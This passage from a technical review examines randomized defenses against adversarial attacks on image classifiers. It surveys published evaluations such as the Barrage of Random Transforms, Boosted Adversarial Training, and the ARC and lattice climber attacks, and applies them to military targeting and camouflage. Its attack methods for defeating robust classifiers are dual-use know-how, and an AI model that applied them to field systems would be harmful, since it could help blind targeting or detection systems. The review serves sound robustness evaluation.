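They also list warning signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
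- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Some images resist even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the limit on changes does not make the attack more successful.

A stronger attacker should never do worse than a weaker one. For example, someone with the parameters can do everything that someone without them can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box attack must be a poor one. The results for random resizing and padding had already shown the first sign, since accuracy was 32.8% under the one-step attack but 62.9% under the many-step attack, which should have been stronger. The comparison is imperfect, because the many-step attack looked for small changes and did not use the full amount of change allowed.

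### The Barrage of Random Transforms

If one random transformation is too weak, a defender can combine many. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak defenses. It picks a random set of transformations and applies them in random order and at random strengths. The transformations include added noise, blurring, color changes, compression and cropping.

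Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. A summary by NVIDIA puts their accuracy under attack at 57.1% on ImageNet with up to 25 transformations, counting an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's top five guesses. The team knew about EOT, unlike the designers of random resizing and padding, and *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) confirms that the original evaluation used it.

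The evaluation was too weak because of how it computed the gradients that EOT averages. Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, round their values and so have no useful gradient. Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to approximate each transformation and used that network's gradient instead.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the Barrage because its designers could not release their code, and tested it on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps. The table gives the accuracy of the nearly complete Barrage and of a version that uses only transformations with exact gradients.

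| Source of the gradients | Nearly complete Barrage | Exact-gradient version |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treating every transformation as if it changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitations were so poor that the attacker did better by leaving the transformations out of the gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each pixel in an imitation's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping can move the contents of a 224-pixel-wide image much further. The imitations had also trained on unaltered images, while most transformations in the Barrage receive images that others have already changed, and one bad imitation in the chain could make the whole gradient inaccurate.

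More EOT samples would not have fixed this, because averaging removes random error but not an error that every sampled gradient shares.

Sitawarin and colleagues next tried to build the strongest defense they could of this type. They used 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply them. Accuracy was 89.0% on clean Imagenette images, 70.8% under standard EOT, and 6.3% under an improved attack. Both attacks used correct gradients, so the gap came from how well each handled the randomness left after averaging.

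The improved attack made three changes. It averaged the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, whereas standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and then averages. It gave more weight to parts of the gradient that tend to agree between models. It used momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones and so averages over time as well as over draws. The defense kept 51% accuracy against the attack without momentum, and 23% against momentum without the other two changes. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results leveled off.

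On CIFAR-10 the tuned defense did better, keeping 29.9% accuracy under the improved attack. Adding adversarial training raised this to 41.3%, but two fixed networks with adversarial training alone reached 45.3% and 46.9%. On Imagenette the random defense with adversarial training reached only 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for the better fixed network. A defender choosing between randomness and adversarial training would do better with adversarial training on both datasets.

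### Ordinary PGD is often enough

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attackers had needed EOT. They repeated published attacks on five random defenses but used only one random draw per step, which is ordinary PGD. All five attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Against random resizing and padding, the attack succeeded every time with 200 gradients, while the original EOT attack had used 30,000 (1,000 steps of 30 draws each).

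Ordinary PGD works here because the defense makes a new draw each time the attacker computes a gradient, so the attack averages over draws as it proceeds. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes from one step to the next, and 30 steps with one draw each have much the same effect as one larger step along the average gradient from 30 draws. In a test of a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw each did as well as 10 steps with five draws each.

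EOT does help when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tested it against randomized smoothing, which adds heavy noise to the image. At the highest noise level, with 1,000 gradients in total, taking 100 steps that each averaged ten draws made the network choose the attacker's class 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each. Most of the published defenses were not random enough for the averaging to matter.

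### Training removes the protection

A defender could add more randomness, but then the network makes mistakes on unattacked inputs. The usual remedy is to train the network on transformed images until it classifies them correctly. Gao and colleagues show that this training also removes the protection the randomness provided.

A network f is invariant to a set of transformations if it assigns x and t(x) the same class for every image x and every transformation t in the set. If the network is invariant, an attacker can ignore the transformations and get the same result. A random transformation can only interfere with an attack to the extent that it changes the network's predictions.

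Gao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line, normally distributed around −1 for one class and +1 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier classifies each input by its sign. The defense adds a random amount with a mean of 1 to the input before classification, and retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate. The defender can then take a majority vote over many draws. The table gives the results of their formulas when the random amount has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move each input by 0.5.

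| | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column is the measure that Gao and colleagues use, and it shows their trade-off. The random shift raises the share of correct answers that survive an attack, but retraining removes part of that gain and voting removes the rest. The last column counts all inputs, including those that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. By that measure, the random shift never helped in this example. It caused more errors without an attack, and the middle column leaves those out.

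The same thing happened with real images. Gao and colleagues applied up to six Barrage transformations to Imagenette photographs. Before retraining, the defense resisted many attacks but reduced accuracy on clean images. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attacks then succeeded nearly every time.

This is a serious problem for military use. A targeting network has to recognize a truck at any size and position in the frame, through blur, poor light and a compressed video link, so its developers will train it on images that vary in these ways. The better this training works, the less protection they can expect from applying the same changes at random.

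Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations can still hinder an adversary who can make only a few queries and does not know which transformations the defender uses. They add that such an adversary may be able to work out the transformations and average over them locally, unless the defender changes the set over time.

### Newer proposals

Researchers still propose defenses that use random or deliberate disturbances. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from signal processing that adding disturbances to a coarse signal and averaging the results can recover fine detail. The defense shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 copies. It runs each copy through most of the network, shifts the resulting internal values back into alignment, averages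 them and classifies the average.

As tested, the method uses every shift on a fixed grid, so despite its name it makes no secret random choices. The same image always gets the same answer, and an attacker can compute the exact gradient through all the shifted copies without EOT.

Lao and colleagues tested this attacker on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network had 46.4% robust accuracy against 100 steps of PGD. The defense raised this to 55.2% in the standard test, and to 52.4% when the attacker took every shifted copy into account. The six-point gain against the adaptive attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, is useful, but most of the robustness came from the adversarial training. The paper also reports 49.8% against AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, but no adaptive version of that test. It also has no adaptive figure for some of its largest gains, such as a rise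 from 0.03% to 65.4% for a network without adversarial training.

They describe the memory an adaptive attack needs as a further advantage, since it rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for one ImageNet-sized image. A good consumer graphics card has that much memory, and an attacker with less could process the copies one at a time. An enemy designing camouflage can also spend weeks on a single pattern, and Athalye and colleagues had already argued that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

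A defense can also use random disturbances only during training. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a graphics processor with its voltage lowered enough to cause small random errors in its arithmetic. These networks resisted PGD better than networks trained at normal voltage, and power use fell by more than a third. The finished network runs at normal voltage and always gives the same answer to the same input, so ordinary PGD is a suitable test.

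Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report much higher robustness for oscillatory predictive learning. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit has a direction that rotates over time, and neighboring units pull that direction toward their own, which may keep a small disturbance from growing. The units start in random states, so the network's answers are partly random even though the image does not change. Before learning the classes, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

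The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.8% |
| Square attack, using only the network's scores | 81.8% |
| AutoAttack in its random mode, 20 EOT draws per step | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 EOT draws per step | 76.1% |
| PGD images made on an ordinary network and transferred | 70.6% |

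Habibi and colleagues use 76.6% as their main result. But the transferred images, made by an attacker with no access to the network, did more damage. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, and it means that robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. They also point out that the Square attack, another black-box attack, did less damage than the white-box attacks, as it should.

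There are good reasons to expect the oscillator network's accuracy to be lower under a stronger attack. Sitawarin and colleagues found that AutoAttack's random mode left their tuned defense with 88.6% accuracy, while their own attack left it with 6.3%. They explain that AutoAttack usually stops as soon as an image fools the network once, but against a random defense that one success may be luck. The PGD test of the oscillator network also stopped at 100 steps, while the improved attack on random transformations needed more than 1,000.

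The network's robustness also depends heavily on the number of dimensions in which each oscillator rotates. When Habibi and colleagues increased it from two to four, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suspect that two-dimensional units are so tightly coupled that an attacker cannot push them individually. The two-dimensional network may instead have the same weaknesses and only make the gradient harder to follow. A longer attack with momentum, like the one that broke the tuned transformations, would help decide between these explanations.

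## A random choice between two networks

Rather than change the input at random, as the defenses in the last section did, a defender can pick the network at random. Pinot and colleagues argued for this in 2020 with two theorems and an experiment. The theorems describe a simplified game in which any fixed classifier does worse than some random choice between two classifiers. In the experiment, a pair of networks built on this idea looked much more robust than a single network with adversarial training. Two years later, a better attack showed that pairs of this kind were less robust than one of their members alone.

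### A game with no stable outcome

In the game, every input belongs to one of two classes, plus or minus. The defender chooses a classifier, and the adversary chooses how to move each input, by up to a distance ε. The adversary tries to maximize

(share of inputs the classifier gets wrong) − λ · (share of inputs moved)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for moving an input. The penalty represents effort or the risk of detection. In another version of the game, the penalty depends on how far the input is moved.

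If the adversary faced no penalty for moving inputs, it could push every input toward the decision boundary, even those that cannot reach it. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves. The defender's best boundary stays in the same place after such an attack, so neither side can gain by changing its choice, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium.

The first theorem states that if the adversary incurs a penalty for moving inputs, no equilibrium exists unless the adversary or the defender randomizes. Consider the strip of a classifier's plus region that lies within ε of the boundary. The adversary moves the plus inputs in this strip across the boundary, where the classifier calls them minus, and moves nearby minus inputs into the strip, where the classifier calls them plus. The strip already held some minus inputs, because the theorem assumes that the classes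 overlap everywhere. The adversary avoids the penalty by leaving these alone, since the classifier already gets them wrong. The strip now holds only minus inputs, so the defender would do better to relabel it minus. But that produces a new classifier with a new boundary, which the adversary can attack in the same way.

Adversarial training is one round of this cycle. Pinot and colleagues conclude that it can never produce a perfect defense, because a classifier trained against one attack always has a different best attack. They also conclude that an attack designed to work on any classifier is never as good as one tailored to a particular classifier. This favors a defender whose choice of classifier the adversary can't predict.

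### Mixing a classifier with its best reply

The second theorem shows how to improve on any fixed classifier h₁. Let h₂ be the classifier that does best against the adversary's best attack on h₁. The defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. If α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ, the adversary's best score against the mix is lower than its best score against h₁ alone.

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing of two classes of points on either side of a straight boundary. An adversary can attack 8 of the points. Adversarial training bends the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, so 7 attacks succeed. An even mix of the original classifier and its best reply leaves 2 of the old attacks fully effective. The other 6 now work half the time, as do 3 new ones, for an average of 2 + 6 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 6.5.

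The proof also shows how large the guaranteed gain is. Under attack, h₁ gets every minus input in or near the strip wrong, while the mix gets them right whenever it draws h₂. The risk therefore falls by 1 − α times these inputs' share of all inputs. The mix also exposes plus inputs from deeper inside the plus region, which the adversary can now move into the strip to fool h₂. That attack works with probability 1 − α and carries a penalty of λ. Because the theorem requires α to be greater than 1 − λ, the penalty exceeds the adversary's expected gain, and the adversary leaves these inputs where they are.

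So the guaranteed gain approaches zero as λ does. If λ is 0.1, the defender can only use h₂ less than 10% of the time. If the minus inputs that benefit make up a quarter of all inputs, the risk then falls by less than 2.5 percentage points.

As in the 2008 spam study, the attacker incurs a penalty for attacking. This is realistic for physical camouflage, since an enemy might not repaint a truck for a one-in-ten chance of fooling a drone, but tests on image benchmarks impose no such penalty.

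The theorem also assumes that the adversary does not randomize, but this does not affect the result. If the adversary knows the probability of each network being used, choosing at random among several alterations succeeds only as often as those alterations do on average, so always using the best one works at least as well. Randomizing could affect whether an equilibrium exists, however, and Pinot and colleagues left that question open for the case where both sides may randomize.

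### Boosted Adversarial Training

Finding the exact best reply is impractical for neural networks, so Pinot and colleagues approximated it with a procedure they call Boosted Adversarial Training:

1. Train a network with adversarial training. Call it the hardened network.
2. Attack the hardened network with PGD on every training image and save the altered images.
3. Train a partner network on the altered images in the ordinary way, with the correct labels.
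4. For each decision, pick one of the two at random. In the main experiments, the partner had a probability of 20%.

The partner learns to classify exactly the images that fool the hardened network, so an attack on one should fail against the other.

On CIFAR-10, the pair had 80% accuracy on clean images and 55% under PGD, compared with 83% and 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the pair had 40% robust accuracy and adversarial training had 26%. Part of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from using a better hardened network, which had 46% robust accuracy by itself. Choosing randomly between the two networks accounted for the other 9 points or so.

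Pinot and colleagues tested the pair against an attacker who knew both networks and the probability of choosing each, and who followed the average of their gradients. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) with networks in place of random transformations. With only two networks, the attacker could compute the average exactly, without sampling. The attack ran for 100 steps from three random starting points, and doubling the steps did not change the results. When the researchers raised the limit on changes to the input, accuracy fell to zero, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

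### Why the average can point the wrong way

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this attack can fail even when a successful one exists. The problem is easiest to see with two simple models in a plane.

Suppose an input lies at the point (0, 0) and the adversary can move it a distance of up to 1 in any direction. Model A misclassifies everything to the right of the vertical line x = 0.8, and Model B misclassifies everything above the horizontal line y = 0.8. The defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The region where both models are wrong has its corner at (0.8, 0.8), which is 1.13 away and out of reach. The adversary can therefore fool only one of the models, and succeeds at most half the time.

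The table compares three moves of length 1. The last column uses the standard loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the input's distance from the model's line, negative once the input has crossed it.

| Move | End point | Fools A | Fools B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | Yes | No | 0.58 |
| Up | (0, 1) | No | Yes | 0.58 |
| Diagonal | (0.71, 0.71) | No | No | 0.65 |

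A's gradient points right and B's points up, so their average points along the diagonal. An attacker who follows the average stops just short of both lines and fools neither model. The attack is designed to maximize average loss, and the diagonal move does this by making both models less confident. Moving only right or only up would fool one model but leave the other as confident as before.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for models with straight boundaries, each step of the averaging attack is the same as a step of PGD against a single model whose weights are an average of the members' weights. This blended model need not resemble any member. In the example, the attack moves the input toward a diagonal boundary that belongs to neither A nor B.

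In a more extreme case, the two models' gradients point in exactly opposite directions and can cancel out, so the attack never leaves its starting point. This would happen to the inputs at 0 in Meunier and colleagues' example.

Boosted Adversarial Training trains the second network on images that raise the hardened network's loss, so a change that raises one network's loss tends to lower the other's. The stronger this effect is, the less useful the average of their gradients is to an attacker.

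The example also shows why the original checks did not reveal the problem. Running the attack for more steps would leave it at the same point on the diagonal. With a limit of 1.2 instead of 1, the diagonal move would reach (0.85, 0.85) and fool both models, raising the attack's success rate from zero to 100%. A fall in accuracy to zero at a high limit is therefore weak evidence of the attack's strength at a lower one.

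A year before the defense appeared, Perdomo and Singer (2019) warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that an attack on the average of several classifiers "may be arbitrarily ineffective". In their test on 100 images and five public ImageNet networks, an attack on the averaged outputs left the networks with a mean accuracy of 26.2%. An attack with a different loss, which stops counting a network once it is wrong, lowered this to 16.2%.

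### Attacking the members one by one

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack is called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. For models with straight boundaries, it works as follows:

1. Put the models in order of probability, most likely first.
2. For the first model, find the direction of the shortest path across its boundary and move the input as far as the limit allows in that direction.
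3. For the next model, add a push toward its boundary, strong enough to cross if the boundary is within reach, and scale the total change back to the limit.
4. Work out how often the whole ensemble would now be right. Keep the new change if this is no higher than before, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining models.

In the example, ARC moves the input to the right and fools A, so it succeeds half the time, which is the best possible result. The important difference from the averaging attack is step 4, where ARC scores each change by the number of wrong answers, weighted by probability, rather than by a loss that can rise while every answer stays correct. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all the models have straight boundaries and are correct to begin with, ARC will fool at least one of them whenever that is possible.

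Neural networks have curved boundaries. ARC therefore treats each network's boundaries as straight near the current image, and goes through the ensemble many times. The proof no longer applies, so the evidence that ARC works against neural networks is experimental.

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained pairs with Boosted Adversarial Training, using five network designs. They chose the selection probabilities that did best against the averaging attack, which gave the hardened network about a 90% chance of being selected. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

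| Network design | Hardened network alone, PGD | Pair, averaging attack | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Every pair looked much better than its hardened network under the averaging attack, but did worse under ARC than the hardened network did under PGD. The same reversal occurred on three other benchmarks, including ImageNet.

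The first and last columns use different attacks, which exaggerates the pairs' disadvantage. Even against a single network, ARC is slightly stronger than PGD, and it lowered the hardened ResNet-20's accuracy to 42.4%. The fairest comparison is therefore between 40.7% with the partner and 42.4% without it. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, the pair did best under ARC when the hardened network was used every time.

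The reason is the partner, whose robust accuracy was 0% when an adversary attacked it directly. This alone shows that the 61.1% was far too high. On the 54.3% of images where PGD can fool the hardened network, the adversary attacks that network, and the pair is right at most 10% of the time. On the other 45.7%, the adversary attacks the partner, and the pair is right 90% of the time. The pair's robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.543 × 0.1 + 0.457 × 0.9, or about 47%. If the partner in the original experiment also had 0% robust accuracy, the same calculation gives at most about 48% for the pair that scored 55%.

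An even simpler attack, running ordinary PGD on the hardened network and ignoring its partner, would have raised suspicion. When the hardened network was chosen with a probability of 80% or more, this attack did much more damage than the averaging attack, which is a warning sign similar to those for gradient masking.

Random starts and restarts did not help the averaging attack. It left the ResNet-20 pair at 62.8% with a random start and 63.0% with ten restarts, both slightly better for the defender than the original 61.1%. Restarts let the attacker choose the image with the highest average loss, but that image may fool fewer models, as the two-line example shows.

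The pair had therefore survived the original test because the attack was weak, which proved little about the pair's own robustness. A military buyer who trusted that test would have accepted a system in which one decision in five or ten came from a network with no robustness at all. An enemy who captured the system could have run ARC on it, since ARC needs only the two networks and the probability of choosing each.

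The experiment does not refute the second theorem, because it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The partner network only approximated the best reply, and the attacker faced no penalty for altering an image. The theorem does not guarantee a gain in that case.

Random choice did help a little when all the networks were robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight networks separately with adversarial training, each with about 62% robust accuracy under a different limit on changes. The averaging attack and ARC gave similar results for this ensemble, and choosing among all eight raised robust accuracy by less than 3 points. ARC also reduced accuracy far more than the averaging attack did on some ensembles whose members were trained to fail in different ways.

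### The lattice climber attack

ARC can also miss an attack that fools both models. If the two lines in the example are moved from 0.8 to 0.7, the corner where both models are wrong is just within reach, at a distance of 0.99. The averaging attack moves along the diagonal to (0.71, 0.71) and fools both. ARC first moves right to (1, 0), which fools A. It then adds a step toward B's line and scales the result back to length 1, which puts the input at about (0.39, 0.92). This fools B but no longer fools A, so ARC succeeds only half the time when it could succeed every time.

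Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, designed an attack to handle both situations. It keeps a pool of models that the current altered input fools, and tries to enlarge the pool one model at a time:

1. Start with an empty pool and the unaltered input.
2. Add the next model to the pool, usually in order of probability.
3. Use PGD to look for one change that fools every model in the pool.
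4. If it finds one, keep the change and the new model. Otherwise, remove the new model and go back to the previous change.
5. Continue until every model has had its turn.

The name comes from the mathematical term for ordering groups of models so that larger groups sit above the smaller ones they contain. The attack climbs from one group to a larger one as long as a single change to the input can fool every model in the larger group.

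Step 3 uses a loss that Perdomo and Singer had proposed for this purpose. For a model with a straight boundary, the loss is max(s, 0), where s is again the distance from the line. The loss falls to zero when the model becomes wrong, and making the model more wrong does not reduce it further. The pool's total loss is zero only if every model in it is wrong. With the lines at 0.7, the attack can start from (1, 0), where A is wrong, and move toward B's line until both models are wrong. With the lines at 0.8, B cannot be added to the pool, and the attack keeps the change that fools A.

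For two-class models with straight boundaries, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the attack ends with a group that no further model can join. This may not be the best group, since taking the models in a different order could lead to a larger one. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for many models. With only two models, the attack finds the best result if it starts with the more probable model. As with ARC, the guarantees do not extend to neural networks.

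The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several ensembles that pick a member at random, with equal, nearly equal or learned probabilities. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most just under 8 brightness steps.

| Ensemble | Averaging attack | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks with adversarial training | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| Five networks, each trained against attacks on the ensemble | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
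| Three networks trained to have dissimilar gradients | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Eight networks trained to have dissimilar gradients | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

The lattice climber was the strongest attack on the first three ensembles, even though the other attacks had more steps and the averaging attack also had five restarts. Against the eight networks in the last row, the averaging attack was the strongest by a wide margin. ARC was weaker than the averaging attack in two of the four rows. No single attack is reliable for every ensemble, so a tester should run all three and score each image by its result under the attack that works best against it.

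The ensemble in the second row comes from *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), which tries to repair the defense. Its method, BARRE, starts with a hardened network, as Boosted Adversarial Training does. It then trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble, including the new network itself, so that no member is left defenseless. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way had 47.4% robust accuracy when Dbouk and Shanbhag tested them with ARC, and the lattice climber later reduced this to 46.1% under a slightly tighter limit.

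Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that this is close to the 45.7% of a single hardened ResNet-20, and conclude that an ensemble's robustness depends mostly on that of its members. But the single network's 45.7% was measured with PGD, and ARC lowered it to 42.4%, so using five networks may have added a few points. Each decision still requires running only one network, but the defender has to train and store five.

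## When a random mixture can beat every fixed classifier

The failure of Boosted Adversarial Training left open whether a random choice among networks can ever be more robust than the best fixed classifier. Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for any given fixed classifier, some random choice does better. A 2023 theorem shows that, with two classes, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as any random one. Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the attacker. The answer also depends heavily on the number of classes and on which classifiers the defender can build.

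### What an equilibrium guarantees

Meunier and colleagues studied the game in which both sides may randomize and altering an input carries no penalty. The defender chooses probabilities over its models, and the attacker chooses probabilities over the altered versions of each input. Whichever side commits second has the advantage of responding to the other's probabilities. The duality gap is the difference in risk between the two orders of play.

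They proved that this gap is zero under mild conditions. A defender who publishes their probabilities and hides only the draw can therefore do as well as one who sees the attacker's probabilities before choosing.

In their example with inputs at −1, 0 and +1, a fair coin toss between the two models limits the risk to 3/4. An attacker who also tosses a coin to decide whether to push each input at 0 left or right can guarantee a risk of 3/4 against either model. Neither side can then gain by changing its probabilities, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

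The theorem does not guarantee that randomizing helps. If one fixed classifier is the best choice, the defender's equilibrium strategy can be to use it every time. With infinitely many possible models, the defender may be able to get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium risk but not reach it. Finding the equilibrium is also hard, since computing the attacker's best response is usually NP-hard.

In practice, the gain was small. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks on CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy by just over one percentage point compared with adversarial training of a single network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Their tests predate ARC, so a stronger attack might reduce the gain.

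### With two classes, some vote does as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved the two-class theorem by turning a random classifier into a family of fixed ones. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "plus" to input x. Each cutoff t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that answers "plus" whenever h(x) is greater than t.

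Suppose an input has the label "minus", and the attacker can alter it to raise h to 0.7 but no higher. The random classifier gets the altered input wrong 70% of the time. The same input fools every fixed classifier with a cutoff below 0.7, and no alteration fools the others. So if we picked the cutoff uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the attack would also succeed 70% of the time. For a "plus" input, the attacker lowers h instead, and the same reasoning applies.

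Averaging over all inputs gives

risk of the random classifier = average over t of (risk of the fixed classifier with cutoff t)

An average cannot be lower than every number in it, so at least one cutoff gives a fixed classifier with no more risk than the random one. The equation is exact for any finite set of models. For an infinite set, the random classifier's risk may be higher than the average, which strengthens the conclusion.

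For a randomized ensemble, h(x) is the total probability of the models that predict "plus", so each cutoff corresponds to a weighted vote. With three equally likely models, there are three possible votes, which require one, two or all three models to predict "plus". If the randomized ensemble has a risk of 45%, the risks of these three votes average 45%, so the best one, which isn't necessarily the majority vote, has a risk of 45% or less.

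In the example with inputs on a line, the coin toss corresponds to two votes. Answering "plus" if either model does has a risk of 1, and answering "plus" only if both do has a risk of 1/2. The average is 3/4, the risk of the coin toss. The two models never answer "plus" together, so the second vote always answers "minus". It is more robust than the coin toss because it ignores its input, which would also make it useless as a target detector.

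The equation does not hold when there is a penalty for altering inputs, so the 2020 result does not contradict this one. Suppose the attacker can raise h from 0 to 0.3 and the penalty is 0.4. Attacking the random classifier is not worthwhile, because the expected gain of 0.3 is less than the penalty. Against a fixed classifier with a cutoff below 0.3, the same attack is certain to succeed, so it is worth the penalty.

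Even without a penalty, a defender whose drone has only a small computer may prefer a random choice, because a vote takes more computation.

### Why a mixture can beat all its members

The fixed classifier in the two-class theorem is often not among those the defender started with. For example, a vote between two classifiers with straight boundaries can produce a boundary with a corner. If the defender can use only straight boundaries, choosing randomly between two of them may work better than using any single one.

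Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure this benefit with what they call the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. For each input, take the probability of drawing a model that the attacker could fool if it knew the draw. Then subtract the highest probability of drawing a model that one particular alteration fools. They prove that

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

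If the adversary knew which member had been drawn, the defender's risk would be the average of the members' risks. The gap between that average and the mixture's risk is therefore the reduction in risk from keeping the draw secret. The mixture beats its best member only if this gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

In one of their examples, half of all inputs are at a single point and belong to one class. The rest are split equally among three other points and belong to the other class. No straight boundary has a risk below 1/3 under attack, and two different boundaries reach 1/3. An even mix of those two has a risk of 1/4. The mix does better by 1/12 because the attacker can push one point, which has a sixth of the inputs, across either boundary but not across both at once. By the cutoff argument, some vote between the two boundaries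 must do at least as well as the mix. Every fixed classifier's risk in this example is a multiple of 1/6, so that vote has a risk of at most 1/6.

Mixing gains nothing if the models' boundaries are parallel, because an alteration that crosses the farthest boundary within reach also crosses all the nearer ones. This could happen if a defender made several models by adjusting the alarm threshold of one network.

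Randomizing also cannot help if, for any two classifiers the defender can use, the defender can also use the classifier that answers "plus" when at least one of them does and the classifier that answers "plus" only when both do. The set of all possible two-class classifiers has this property, but the set of networks that fit on a particular computer generally does not.

### Three objects that can be confused in pairs

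With three or more classes, a random rule can beat every fixed rule. Suppose a classifier must tell apart a truck, a tank and a missile launcher, which appear equally often. The enemy can make any two of them produce the same image, but not all three.

A fixed rule must give one answer to the image that could be a truck or a tank, so the enemy can use that image to hide whichever vehicle the rule does not name. The same is true of the other two pairs. A fixed rule can therefore protect at most one of the three vehicles, so its robust accuracy is at most 1/3.

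A random rule can toss a coin between the two vehicles that could have produced the image. It is right half the time on every vehicle, whichever disguise the enemy uses. No random rule can do better. If a, b and c are the probabilities of being right on the three vehicles under the worst disguise, then a + b, b + c and a + c are each at most 1, because each pair shares an image. Adding these gives a + b + c ≤ 3/2, or an average of at most 1/2.

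The random rule is the same as an even mix of two fixed rules:

| The image could be | Rule 1 answers | Rule 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truck or tank | Truck | Tank |
| Tank or launcher | Tank | Launcher |
| Launcher or truck | Launcher | Truck |

Each rule has a robust accuracy of zero. The enemy can beat Rule 1 by making the truck look like the launcher, and Rule 2 by making it look like the tank. But no single disguise beats both rules, so a random mix of the two is right half the time. If the enemy learns which rule was drawn, the mix's robust accuracy falls to zero, while a fixed rule that always favors the truck would still have a robust accuracy of 1/3.

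The cutoff argument fails here because the attacker can push the truck's image in two directions. With only two classes, there is one wrong answer, and the same altered input works best against every cutoff.

The gain also depends on how common each type of vehicle is. A fixed rule can protect the most common type, so randomizing helps in this example only if every type makes up less than half of the total. If 60% of the vehicles are trucks, a fixed rule that protects trucks has a robust accuracy of 60%, and no random rule does better.

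*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extended this example to any number of classes K. If every pair of objects can share an image but no three can, the best fixed rule protects 1/K of the objects and the best random rule is right half the time, so the advantage of randomizing approaches 50 percentage points as K grows.

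*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that represents each object as a point and links the objects that the attacker can make look alike. The best random rule then comes from a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Finding the best fixed rule is much harder, because each object is either protected or not.

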